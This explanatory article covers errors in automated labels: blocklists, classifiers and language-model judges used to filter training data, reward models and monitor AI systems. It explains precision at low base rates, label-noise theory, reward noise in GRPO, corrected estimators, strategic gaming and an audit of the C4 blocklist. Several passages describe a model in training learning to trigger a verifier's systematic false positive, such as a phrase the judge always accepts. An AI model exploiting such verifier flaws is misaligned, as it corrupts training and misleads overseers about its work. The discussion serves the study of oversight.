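# Errors and gaming in automated content labels used to train and oversee AI systems

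## What automated content labels are and how their errors are counted

An automated content label is a category or score that a program assigns to a piece of content, such as "toxic", "high quality", "dangerous biology" or "correct answer". Companies that build or host AI systems depend on these labels because they handle far more text than people could read. The web collections used to train language models contain tens of billions of documents. *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (Winder, Marsden and Rotundo, 2023), a study commissioned by the British regulator Ofcom, found that the largest social media platforms act on billions of events a day. Programs decide most of these cases alone, and they get some of them wrong. These errors matter because the labels determine what a model learns, what its training rewards and what the people responsible for it see.

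A labeller is whatever assigns the label, whether a list of keywords, a trained classifier, a language model with instructions, or a person. Researchers test a labeller by comparing its output with gold labels, which they treat as true and usually get from experts.

### From word lists to language models

The least expensive way to label text is with a list. A blocklist holds words or phrases, and a program labels any text that contains one of them. An address list is used to label pages by their web addresses, on the assumption that pages from the same site are similar. Lists can also produce scores. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, work done at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compiled names connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and scored each document by how densely those names occurred in it. The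 weakness of this method is that the same name can appear in a recipe for a nerve agent and in a history of the treaty that bans it.

Classifiers that work from word counts need somewhat more computation. The usual choice is fastText, which gives every word and short run of words a learned set of numbers, averages them over the document and turns the average into a score. Developers train it on examples of what they do and do not want, and it runs on ordinary processors. An encoder model such as BERT is a neural network that processes the words of a passage together, so each word's contribution depends on its neighbours. Developers fine-tune it by continuing its training on labelled examples. Encoders often have a length limit. The one in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) processed only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each document,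 on the assumption that the opening represents the rest.

The most expensive labeler is a large language model with a prompt that describes the category. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary classifier, which learns a boundary from thousands of examples that people sorted under a policy but never receives the policy itself. A prompted model receives the policy along with the content, so changing the policy requires a new document but no new training.

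Labelling methods differ greatly in how much computing they need. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling 15 trillion tokens takes about 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors using a classifier built on a language model, and 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors using fastText. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters labelled 1.4 documents a second per graphics processor, while a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters labelled about 70. Essential AI used the smaller model to label 23.6 billion documents in roughly 90,000 graphics-processor hours, which would have taken about 4.7 million hours at the larger model's speed.

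So developers commonly have an expensive labeller mark a sample and train a cheaper one to copy it. Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, did this in two stages for Turkish web text. A language model first scored about 6,000 documents for quality from 0 to 5. A fastText classifier trained directly on those scores reached only 54% accuracy, while a Turkish BERT model matched the exact score 70.7% of the time but processed just 96.5 documents a second. They then trained a second fastText classifier on BERT's keep-or-discard decisions for some 480,000 documents. It processed 8,880 documents a second and agreed with BERT on 94.4% of new documents. Their description of this as a speed-up without loss of accuracy is too generous, because the 94.4% measures only agreement with BERT, which was itself trained on a language model's scores, and involves no human judgement of the documents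 at any stage.

Moderation systems save money in a different way, by using only the cheap labeller for most content. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers on all content and sends only what they flag to a slower model that reasons about the policy. That reasoning has still used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches.

More expensive labelers do not always produce better labels. *GneissWeb* (2025) cites earlier work in which fastText, trained on carefully chosen examples, picked useful training documents better than a prompted language model did. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the company's policy-reading models.

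### What the labels are used for

One use of labels is to choose training data. In a pretraining filter, labels are used to choose which documents a model sees in its first and largest stage of training. Such a filter may remove a subject altogether, as Anthropic's weapons filter was meant to do, or only change the proportions of different subjects or kinds of text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers used fastText to sort web text by 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, then drew the training mixture from the resulting 480 bins. An error at this stage wrongly includes or excludes a document, and is likely to go unnoticed.

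Labels are also used to train models directly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, an automatic check called a verifier assigns each one a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that earn higher rewards. The verifier may compare the answer with a stored solution, run software tests, or use a judge, which is a language model that grades other text. Models can also be trained on labelled examples. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) presents a toxicity dataset in which the language model GPT-4o annotated 125,000 Reddit comments for training and native speakers annotated just under 3,000 for testing. A model trained on the larger set learns GPT-4o's idea of toxicity, including its mistakes.

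The remaining use is oversight, where labels show the people in charge what a system or its users are doing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. People could not produce such figures by reading the messages themselves. Other monitors watch the AI system itself for misconduct, which is usually rare too. This rarity matters more than almost anything else about the labeller.

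### Counting the errors

Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 break a rule. The base rate, the share of items that deserve the label, is 0.1%. The company's classifier flags 95% of the conversations that break the rule and 1% of those that do not. Each conversation falls into one of the four cells of a confusion table.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
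| Breaks the rule | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Does not break it | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,990 innocent conversations with a flag are false positives. The 50 that slipped through are false negatives. When the label is a reward, a false positive is a wrong answer marked correct and a false negative is a correct answer marked wrong. Recall is the share of deserving items that get the label, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of undeserving items that get it, here 1%. Precision is the share of labelled items that deserve the label: 950 of 10,940, or about 8.7%. More than nine flags in ten are wrong, although the classifier judges 99% of all conversations correctly. (A program that never flagged anything would score 99.9% on that last count, which is why overall accuracy is close to useless for rare events.)

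Writing b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, precision is

b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies this formula to monitors that look for unethical behaviour in AI agents. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, precision is 99% when half of all conversations break the rule, 49% when one in a hundred does, and below 1% at the one-in-ten-thousand rate that OpenAI reports for signs of psychosis or mania. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) shows the same effect in student essays. If 100 of 10,000 essays are machine-written, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of each kind flags 95 machine-written essays and 495 human-written ones, so a flagged essay has only a 16% chance of being machine-written.

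Precision tends to look better in testing than in use, because researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited a commercial text-safety service for platforms with young users, in a study paid for by a software company. On English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), the service caught 92.5% of harmful cases and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Precision on the balanced test set was 95.7%. If one message in a hundred were harmful, the same two rates would give a precision of about 18%, and Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound, which allows for sampling error in both rates, is 8.3%. The F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall into one number, also depends on the base rate. It is 0.16 in the worked example, but the same classifier would score 0.97 on a balanced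 set. Winder and colleagues report that platforms aim for scores near 95% on measures of this sort. Without knowing the test set's base rate, a moderator can infer little from such a score about how many flags will be correct.

Even a very good labeller can have low precision on real traffic when the events it looks for are rare. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed 600 conversations from a mental-health chatbot without seeing the automatic labels. The research team included staff of the company behind the chatbot. Six conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A language-model judge had flagged all six and five of the other 594, so its false-positive rate was under 1% but its precision was only 54.5%. Its perfect recall should be treated with some caution because it rests on six conversations, and the 95% confidence interval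 reaches down to 54%. Recall is hard to measure for rare events because reviewers must first find enough of them.

A false-positive rate measured on one kind of text also cannot be assumed to hold for another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text with a threshold that gave 1% false positives on benchmark samples of human writing. On web pages collected before 2022, when nearly every flag had to be false, the rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones. In the worked example, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 4.5% with nothing else changed would lower precision from 8.7% to about 2%.

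### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and content gets the label if its score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the content that deserves the label but also wrongly labels more of the rest. The middle row below shows the classifier from the worked example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Violations missed | Innocent flagged | Precision |
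|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44.5% |

The best threshold depends on how the flags are used. The low threshold can work for a first-stage screen if a better labeller checks the flags, but it is unsuitable for a company that suspends accounts automatically.

Lowering a classifier's threshold to find more of the target content can greatly increase how much it keeps overall. Essential AI's simple fastText classifier for mathematics found 74.6% of pages from trusted mathematics sites at a threshold of 0.5, while keeping 3.8% of the web sample. At 0.1, it found 98.5% of those pages but kept 47.9% of the sample. Sometimes a stricter rule removes many flags and misses few important cases. In Stamatis and colleagues' study, the judge examined each conversation four times and flagged 576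 in one batch of 10,000 at least once. Requiring three flags out of four would have cut that to 258, and among the 318 dropped, clinicians found nobody at risk whom the chatbot had left without crisis resources.

A badly placed threshold can also cause errors even when the score separates harmful from harmless content well. In Tuzhykov's test of gambling harm, every harmful English message received a higher risk score than every harmless one, so some threshold would have made no errors. But the service's own rule for recommending action missed 14.4% of the harmful messages. Many platforms use two thresholds and send the "unsure" cases between them to human moderators. Winder and colleagues point out that anyone can improve the program's apparent performance by widening the range between the thresholds, as long as there are enough moderators to review the extra cases.

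### Where the errors come from

An automated label can differ from the gold label for three reasons, each of which needs a different fix. A confusion table does not show which reason applies.

A labeller can get an item wrong. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,000 English chatbot conversations for users mistreating the chatbot, using a set of word patterns, then had a language model check samples of the flags. Patterns for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, were right 82.4% of the time, while those for identity hate were right one time in 76. Patterns for demanding speech kept matching harmless requests for a yes-or-no answer. Trained classifiers make less obvious mistakes of the same kind. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a fastText quality filter whose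 "good" examples were mostly questions with answers, and suggests that the filter had learned to treat news-article formatting as a sign of low quality. Such an error would be systematic because it depends on a feature of the text, and a writer who worked out the preferred format could exploit it.

Labels sometimes disagree because the category is poorly defined. Zeng and colleagues compared their word patterns with the harassment and hate labels of OpenAI's moderation classifier on the same messages. The classifier flagged 10.2% of the messages that the patterns flagged. Both were supposed to indicate hostility, but the patterns targeted abuse and pressure aimed at the chatbot, while the classifier responded to toxic content of any sort, much of it in requests for offensive jokes. More training would not reconcile them, because "hostility" had never been defined precisely. In interviews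 with Winder and colleagues, platforms described the same difficulty in writing rules that define a harm precisely.

Agreement between labellers is a rough test of how clear a definition is. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. Essential AI used a variant of kappa to compare one language model's labels with those of two stronger models, and found 0.88 for a page's broad topic but 0.52 for its technical correctness. A vague definition of correctness could explain the gap, but so could a clear question that is hard to answer.

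Finally, the gold label may be wrong or open to dispute. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects earlier measurements of how well people agree about toxicity and hate speech, which range from 0.25 to 0.5 on scales where 1 is complete agreement. Experts disagree too. According to OpenAI, the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Datasets usually record only the majority label, so in an example from *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), two votes for "offensive" and one for "normal" become "offensive". *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method that instead scores a classifier against each annotator's own stable opinion, and reports that measured performance can then fall drastically. Schouten and colleagues reviewed apparent disagreements in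 their toxicity test set and found that many were defensible readings of the same comment.

Plain mistakes in gold labels do the most damage when the base rate is low. In the earlier example of a million conversations, if the experts who supply the gold labels recognise every real violation but wrongly mark one innocent conversation in a thousand, they will record 1,999 violations, 999 of them false. A perfect labeller tested against those labels would appear to miss about half of the violations.

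## What theory predicts about learning and measuring with wrong labels

Labellers with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage, depending on whether their mistakes are random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, so a model trained on the labels can still learn the right rule, but if a labeller always makes the same mistake about the same kind of text, the model learns to make it too. Much of the theory of wrong labels is about which errors fall into each case.

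### Three models of noise

In the simplest model, every label has the same chance, η, of being wrong. A slightly more realistic model gives each true class its own error rate, so a toxic comment might be labeled harmless 30% of the time and a harmless one labeled toxic 10% of the time. Errors in both models are random in the sense that, once an item's true label is known, its wording, length and author don't help predict whether the assigned label is wrong.

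In the third model, the chance of an error depends on the item, which makes the errors systematic. A blocklist is an extreme case, since it mislabels an innocent page exactly when the page contains a listed word. The errors of prompted language models also fit this model better than the other two. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* that language models often mislabel the difficult items in particular, but their own theorem assumes a fixed error rate for each pair of classes. Theorists often make that assumption because it makes the mathematics much easier.

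Some systematic errors are also exploitable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, calls a systematic false positive exploitable when the model in training can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, a judge makes an exploitable error if it approves any answer that opens with a certain phrase. An error that occurs only on text the model never writes is harmless by comparison.

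### Learning despite random errors

Angluin and Laird introduced the coin-toss model in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988). They imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the recorded outcomes of past inspections. A few of those outcomes are wrong, because the inspection cleared a smuggler or caught a traveller carrying someone else's contraband. They advise choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded outcomes.

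To see why this works, suppose a candidate rule is wrong about a share d of items. It disagrees with the recorded label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. The rate of disagreement is therefore

d × (1 − η) + (1 − d) × η = η + d × (1 − 2η)

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with the labels at rate η. Every other rule disagrees more often, provided that η is below one half. With 20% of labels wrong, the true rule disagrees with 20% of them, and a rule that is wrong about one item in ten disagrees with 26%. With 40% wrong, the two rules disagree with 40% and 42%, so the gap between them shrinks from six percentage points to two. The number of examples needed to tell two rates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the learner needs roughly nine times as many examples at 40% as at 20%.

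Angluin and Laird show that the learner does not have to know the error rate η, only that fewer than half the labels are wrong, because the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules is an estimate of η. Computation is a more serious obstacle, since finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be intractable even for very simple kinds of rule. The learner must also rely on totals or averages over many examples, which a single wrong label barely changes. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* describes an algorithm that instead removes a condition from its rule as soon as one positive example violates it, so a single wrong label can do permanent harm.

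This result depends on the errors being random. Angluin and Laird cite a theorem of Kearns and Li about an adversary who may choose some of the examples and their labels. For most kinds of rule, no algorithm can succeed if the adversary's share of the examples is at least as large as the error allowed in the learned rule. So 5% malicious examples rule out any guarantee of 95% accuracy, even though a learner can cope with 40% random errors.

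Errors that depend on the item can make the method fail even without an adversary. Angluin and Laird give a counterexample with two kinds of item, restated here for content labels. Suppose that every message in a collection is spam and a tenth of the messages are in a dialect. The labeller gets 60% of the dialect messages and 48% of the others wrong. The true rule, that everything is spam, disagrees with 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 49.2% of the labels. The rule that everything except the dialect messages is spam disagrees with 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 47.2%. Because the false rule disagrees with fewer labels, the method favours it, and more data makes that choice more likely.

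The labeller in this example is wrong about most of the dialect messages, but the average error rate doesn't reveal this because it is below one half. If the error rate were below one half for every kind of item, the true rule would still disagree with the fewest labels. Automated labellers often don't meet that condition, because they make the same mistake on every similar item. A blocklist, for example, might mislabel 1% of all pages but 100% of the innocent pages that contain a listed word.

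### Correcting the loss

Classifiers usually learn by reducing a loss, which is a penalty for each prediction that grows as the prediction departs from the label. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show how to change the penalty so that random errors cancel out on average, even when the two classes have different error rates. Write f for the false-positive rate and n for the false-negative rate. For any given prediction, let loss(toxic) and loss(harmless) be the penalties it would deserve under each true label. The corrected penalties are

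recorded label "toxic": [(1 − f) × loss(toxic) − n × loss(harmless)] / (1 − f − n)

recorded label "harmless": [(1 − n) × loss(harmless) − f × loss(toxic)] / (1 − f − n)

These are the solution to two equations, one for each true class, which require the corrected penalty to equal the true penalty on average.

For example, if f = 10% and n = 30%, a prediction that leans towards "toxic" might have a penalty of 0.2 if the comment is toxic and 1.4 if it is harmless. The corrected penalties are then −0.4 when the recorded label is "toxic" and 1.6 when it is "harmless". A truly toxic comment keeps its label 70% of the time, so its average corrected penalty is 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.2, the same as the penalty under the true label. The ordinary loss would average 0.56. For a truly harmless comment, the corrected average is 0.1 × (−0.4) + 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.4, which also matches the penalty under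 the true label.

Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler remedy, which amounts to moving the threshold. At these error rates, a comment with a 50% chance of being toxic has only a 40% chance of being labeled toxic, so a classifier trained on the raw labels should use a threshold of 0.4. At the usual 0.5, it would pass every comment with less than a 67% chance of being toxic.

Both remedies need more data as the errors increase, because the bounds on the classifier's error grow with 1 / (1 − f − n). In the experiments, the methods stayed above 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of labels flipped. Label errors reduced accuracy more on small real datasets. For example, on a dataset of 270 heart patients, the corrected loss gave 83% accuracy with 20% of labels flipped and 57% with 40%.

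The corrected loss takes the error rates as inputs, unlike Angluin and Laird's method. The theorems assume the learner knows these rates. In the experiments, Natarajan and colleagues tried several values and kept those that worked best on held-out noisy data. Moderately wrong values did little harm. A developer with enough gold labels could also measure the rates directly.

A single pair of error rates is not enough when the errors depend on the item. Suppose that f and n are right for most comments, but the labeller marks half of the harmless comments in one dialect as toxic. For those comments, the prediction that leans towards "toxic" has an average corrected penalty of 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.6. The opposite prediction, whose uncorrected penalty is 0.2 if the comment is harmless and 1.4 if it is toxic, has an average corrected penalty of 1.0. Training would therefore push the model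 to call harmless comments in the dialect toxic. The correction causes this harm, since without it the two predictions would have tied at 0.8. It assumes that the labeller often misses toxic comments, so it treats an even mix of labels as evidence of toxicity.

Using separate error rates for the dialect would fix this case, but only if the developer already suspected that the dialect was a source of errors and had gold labels for it. Natarajan and colleagues leave errors that depend on the item to future work. Gupta and Joshi report that a similar correction for rewards failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even when the correction used the true error rates.

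### How much of a training signal survives

The quantity 1 − f − n also determines how much a model can learn from faulty rewards. In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training strengthens the answers whose reward is above the group's average. Suppose that a share c of the answers is correct and that the verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0. A correct answer earns the reward with probability 1 − n and a wrong one with probability f. Writing J for 1 − f − n,

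average reward = c × (1 − n) + (1 − c) × f = f + J × c

correct answer, relative to the average = (1 − n) − (f + J × c) = J × (1 − c)

wrong answer, relative to the average = f − (f + J × c) = −J × c

A perfect verifier would give 1 − c and −c, so random errors multiply the whole signal by J. J, which statisticians call Youden's index, also equals recall minus the false-positive rate. When both error rates equal η, J is the 1 − 2η in Angluin and Laird's formula.

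Unlike precision, J does not depend on the base rate. The classifier in the million-conversation example has a J of 0.94, although more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. A program that never flags anything has a J of zero, although its accuracy is 99.9%.

GRPO also divides each reward by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds that this makes the gap between correct and wrong answers J/σ. Random errors therefore shrink the gap more on hard questions than J alone would suggest. With f = 10% and n = 30% again, J is 0.6. If half of the answers are correct, the gap is 61% of what a perfect verifier would produce. If only one answer in a hundred is correct, it is 19%, because most of the rewards then go to wrong answers.

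The sign of J decides the direction of training. When J is above zero, correct answers get more reward on average, and in Rad and colleagues' equations the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, though more slowly when J is small. When J is zero, as with a verifier that approves 60% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, training favours neither. When J is below zero, wrong answers get more reward and eventually replace correct ones. This would happen with a test suite that passes a common shortcut more often than a proper solution. Rad and colleagues saw the predicted reversal at J = 0 when they trained a model on programming tasks with artificial errors.

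The result that noise only slows learning assumes an idealised training run. The model must sometimes produce a correct answer, or training has no correct answers to strengthen. Developers also often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Gupta and Joshi note that training then settles at a level that depends on J, so random errors also lower the final accuracy.

The more important assumption is that f and n stay fixed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds only for random errors. With systematic errors, the rates can change as the model learns to trigger the errors or to avoid them. For example, a verifier might judge answers correctly except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. At first 1% of answers contain the phrase, and half of answers are correct whether or not they contain it, so the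 false-positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99. Answers with the phrase always earn the reward, while those without it earn it half the time, so training favours the phrase. Once every answer contains it, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is zero.

A systematic false negative usually does less harm, because the model can get more reward by avoiding the outputs that the verifier wrongly rejects. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the initial error rate did not predict how training would end.

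### Counting with a faulty labeller

Wrong labels also distort counts, whether or not anyone trains a model on them. With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of items with a flag is

observed rate = b × r + (1 − b) × f

In the worked example this is 0.1% × 95% + 99.9% × 1% = 1.094%. Anyone who reported the flag rate as the rate of violations would be too high by a factor of eleven. The remedy is to solve the equation for b, a calculation that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out step by step:

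b = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper. Here it gives (1.094% − 1%) / (95% − 1%) = 0.1%, the true figure. The denominator is again J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

Although J is large in the worked example, the correction is still sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the company assumed a rate of 0.9% when the true rate was 1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.21%, about twice the true value. If it assumed 1.1%, the estimate would fall slightly below zero. To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, the company would need gold labels for about 38,000 innocent conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the correction is unbiased when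 the error rates are known, but it is hard to know them precisely enough when the events are rare.

Real calibration sets are often far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and corrected its counts over 65,704 pairs using 164 pairs with known answers. The model made three false positives among 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their confidence intervals, but had to set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%.

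When a labeller flags nothing, the correction formula gives a rate of zero or less whatever the labeller's recall, so it cannot account for defects the labeller missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations from a commercial AI agent, while human reviewers confirmed 23.

The correction also assumes that error rates measured on one collection hold for another. The false-positive rate of the detector of machine-written text rose to 4.5% on English web pages. If the rate in the worked example rose to the same level and a company still used 1% in the formula, it would estimate that 3.8% of conversations broke the rule, 38 times the true share.

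It is safer to have people label a random sample of the collection being measured. The estimator PPI++ starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the whole collection and on the sample. A weight controls the size of the adjustment and can shrink to zero if the judge is useless. But every new collection needs its own human labels.

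### Bias in statistics built on machine labels

Besides counting labels, researchers often study what they are related to, for example whether toxic comments get fewer likes. Random labelling errors make such differences look smaller than they are. Suppose that half of all comments are toxic, that toxic comments average 10 likes and harmless ones 20, and that a classifier randomly mislabels 20% of each kind. The comments labelled toxic will average 12 likes and those labelled harmless 18, so the measured difference is 6 likes instead of 10.

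TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that random label errors in a linear regression with one explanatory variable can only make researchers too cautious. Many researchers conclude from examples like this that the same is true of label errors in general, but it isn't. With several explanatory variables, the part of toxicity's effect that the faulty label misses can show up as the effect of something else. Systematic errors can push an estimate in any direction.

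They demonstrate this with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, on 448,000 human-labelled news-site comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to mislabel comments as toxic when the writers mentioned their race or ethnicity. With the human labels, comments with more likes were slightly more likely to mention race or ethnicity after controlling for toxicity, but this relationship disappeared with Perspective's labels. In a second regression, which predicted toxicity, Perspective's labels produced a small negative effect of likes that the human labels did not support.

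TeBlunthuis and colleagues then simulated four situations in which they knew the true effects. Their artificial classifiers were 71–74% accurate and labelled 1,000 to 10,000 items, of which 100 to 400 also had correct human labels. Regression calibration uses the human-labelled items to predict each true value from the machine label and the other variables. Multiple imputation treats the true labels as missing data, fills them in several times and pools the results. Their own likelihood method models how the classifier's label depends on the true label and the other variables, then weighs both possible true labels for every item without a human label.

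| Where the machine label is used | Errors | Result of ignoring them | Methods that recovered the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory variable | Random | Effect shrinks towards zero | Calibration, multiple imputation, likelihood |
| Explanatory variable | Tied to the outcome | Effect changes sign | Multiple imputation, likelihood |
| Outcome | Random | Biased effect | Likelihood |
| Outcome | Tied to an explanatory variable | Severely biased effect | Likelihood |

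Another method, which modeled the errors using the classifier's confusion table, left some bias in all four situations. This suggests that the usual practice of reporting a classifier's accuracy without correcting the results is inadequate. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers and found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results.

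The simulations show that an analyst can correct for systematic errors, but only with gold labels and a model of the errors that includes whatever the errors depend on. Both were available in the simulations, where human labels were also never wrong and categories were never rare. Using only the human-labelled items also gave unbiased answers in every situation, though with less precision. TeBlunthuis and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to try that first.

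### When people know the rule

The analysis so far assumes that the items stay the same whatever the labeller does, but writers who know how a labeller works may change what they write. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant may then pay to change some features before the classifier is applied. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will pay anything less than 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Jury aims to give each contestant the decision that the original features deserved. In the paper's example, a school selects pupils by the number of books at home because that number predicts success, but parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

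The same reasoning applies to a quality filter that scores web pages from 0 to 100 for formal wording. Suppose that pages with an original score of 50 or more really are good, and that raising a page's score costs its owner 0.5 per point. Owners will raise a page's score by up to three points, since a fourth would bring the total cost to 2.

| Original score | Good page? | Threshold of 50 | Threshold of 53 |
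|---|---|---|---|
| 46 or less | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 47–49 | No | Owner rewrites, accepted | Rejected |
| 50–52 | Yes | Accepted | Owner rewrites, accepted |
| 53 or more | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |

Raising the threshold to 53 removes every error, but the owners of good pages that score 50 to 52 must now rewrite pages that were already good enough. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost to those who deserve acceptance the social burden. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives an example from moderation, in which activists reword inoffensive posts or use screenshots to get them past automated filters.

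The higher threshold works only if Jury has estimated the cost of rewriting correctly. If rewriting costs 0.25 per point, owners will pay for up to seven points, and bad pages with scores of 46 to 49 will get the label again. If it costs 1 per point, owners will pay for only one, and good pages at 50 and 51 will lose the label. When costs differ between owners, a single threshold can cause both errors. As the cost approaches zero, every page can reach any threshold, and the score no longer separates good pages from bad.

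Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury, the classifier's designer, can get close to the best possible accuracy when the cost of changing features has a simple form, roughly the value of the new features minus the value of the old. For general costs, even finding a good approximation is computationally intractable. They tested their approach on spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, where a spammer who removes a malicious link defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the costs was wrong. A labeller should therefore rely on features that are hard to fake.

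Later theory is less reassuring. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that a kind of rule that a program can learn from ordinary examples may become unlearnable once people respond to it, even when a very simple function describes how hard it is for them to change their features. *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) studies a classifier that keeps learning from the people it classifies but never receives their unaltered features. Hardt and colleagues do not think keeping a rule secret is a robust defence, because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions.

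Hardt and colleagues' model treats every change as gaming, often unfairly, because it bases the correct label on Contestant's original features. Suppose the filter counted references to sources instead of formal wording. An owner who adds invented references changes only the label, while one who adds real and relevant references also improves the page. If the owners of pages at 47 to 49 made real improvements, the threshold of 50 would cause no errors, and raising it to 53 would impose a burden without preventing any. Whether owners game the filter or improve their pages depends on whether the feature helps make a page good or merely tends to accompany good pages. Training a classifier on past examples does not reveal which kind a feature is, since both kinds predict quality equally well until someone has a reason to change them.

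A language model in reinforcement learning is in much the same position as Contestant, except that it isn't given the rule. It learns what the verifier accepts from the answers it happens to produce, so the main obstacle to gaming is how rarely it produces an answer that triggers the verifier's error. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for this case the largest gap in the field, because the analysis based on J covers only random errors.

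## Audits of the filters applied to web text

Researchers look for a filter's systematic errors by examining the pages it removes and the pages it keeps. Most pretraining filters work on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in pretraining datasets. Nobody has gold labels for more than a tiny part of it, so auditors usually compare removal rates between groups, compare filters with one another, or read small samples.

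### The C4 blocklist

In 2019 a team at Google built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, to train its language model T5. The team started from one month of Common Crawl and removed every page that contained an entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a mistaken match hides one suggestion. In C4, a single use of "sex" removed the page, whatever its length or subject.

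Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of the corpus with and without the blocklist filter. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%), so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. This is almost inevitable, because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

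When a random sample of 100,000 removed pages was sorted into 50 clusters by vocabulary, 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The remaining 69% of pages were not necessarily all false positives, because Google's team also wanted to remove hateful and obscene text, and a cluster of mostly harmless pages can contain some of it.

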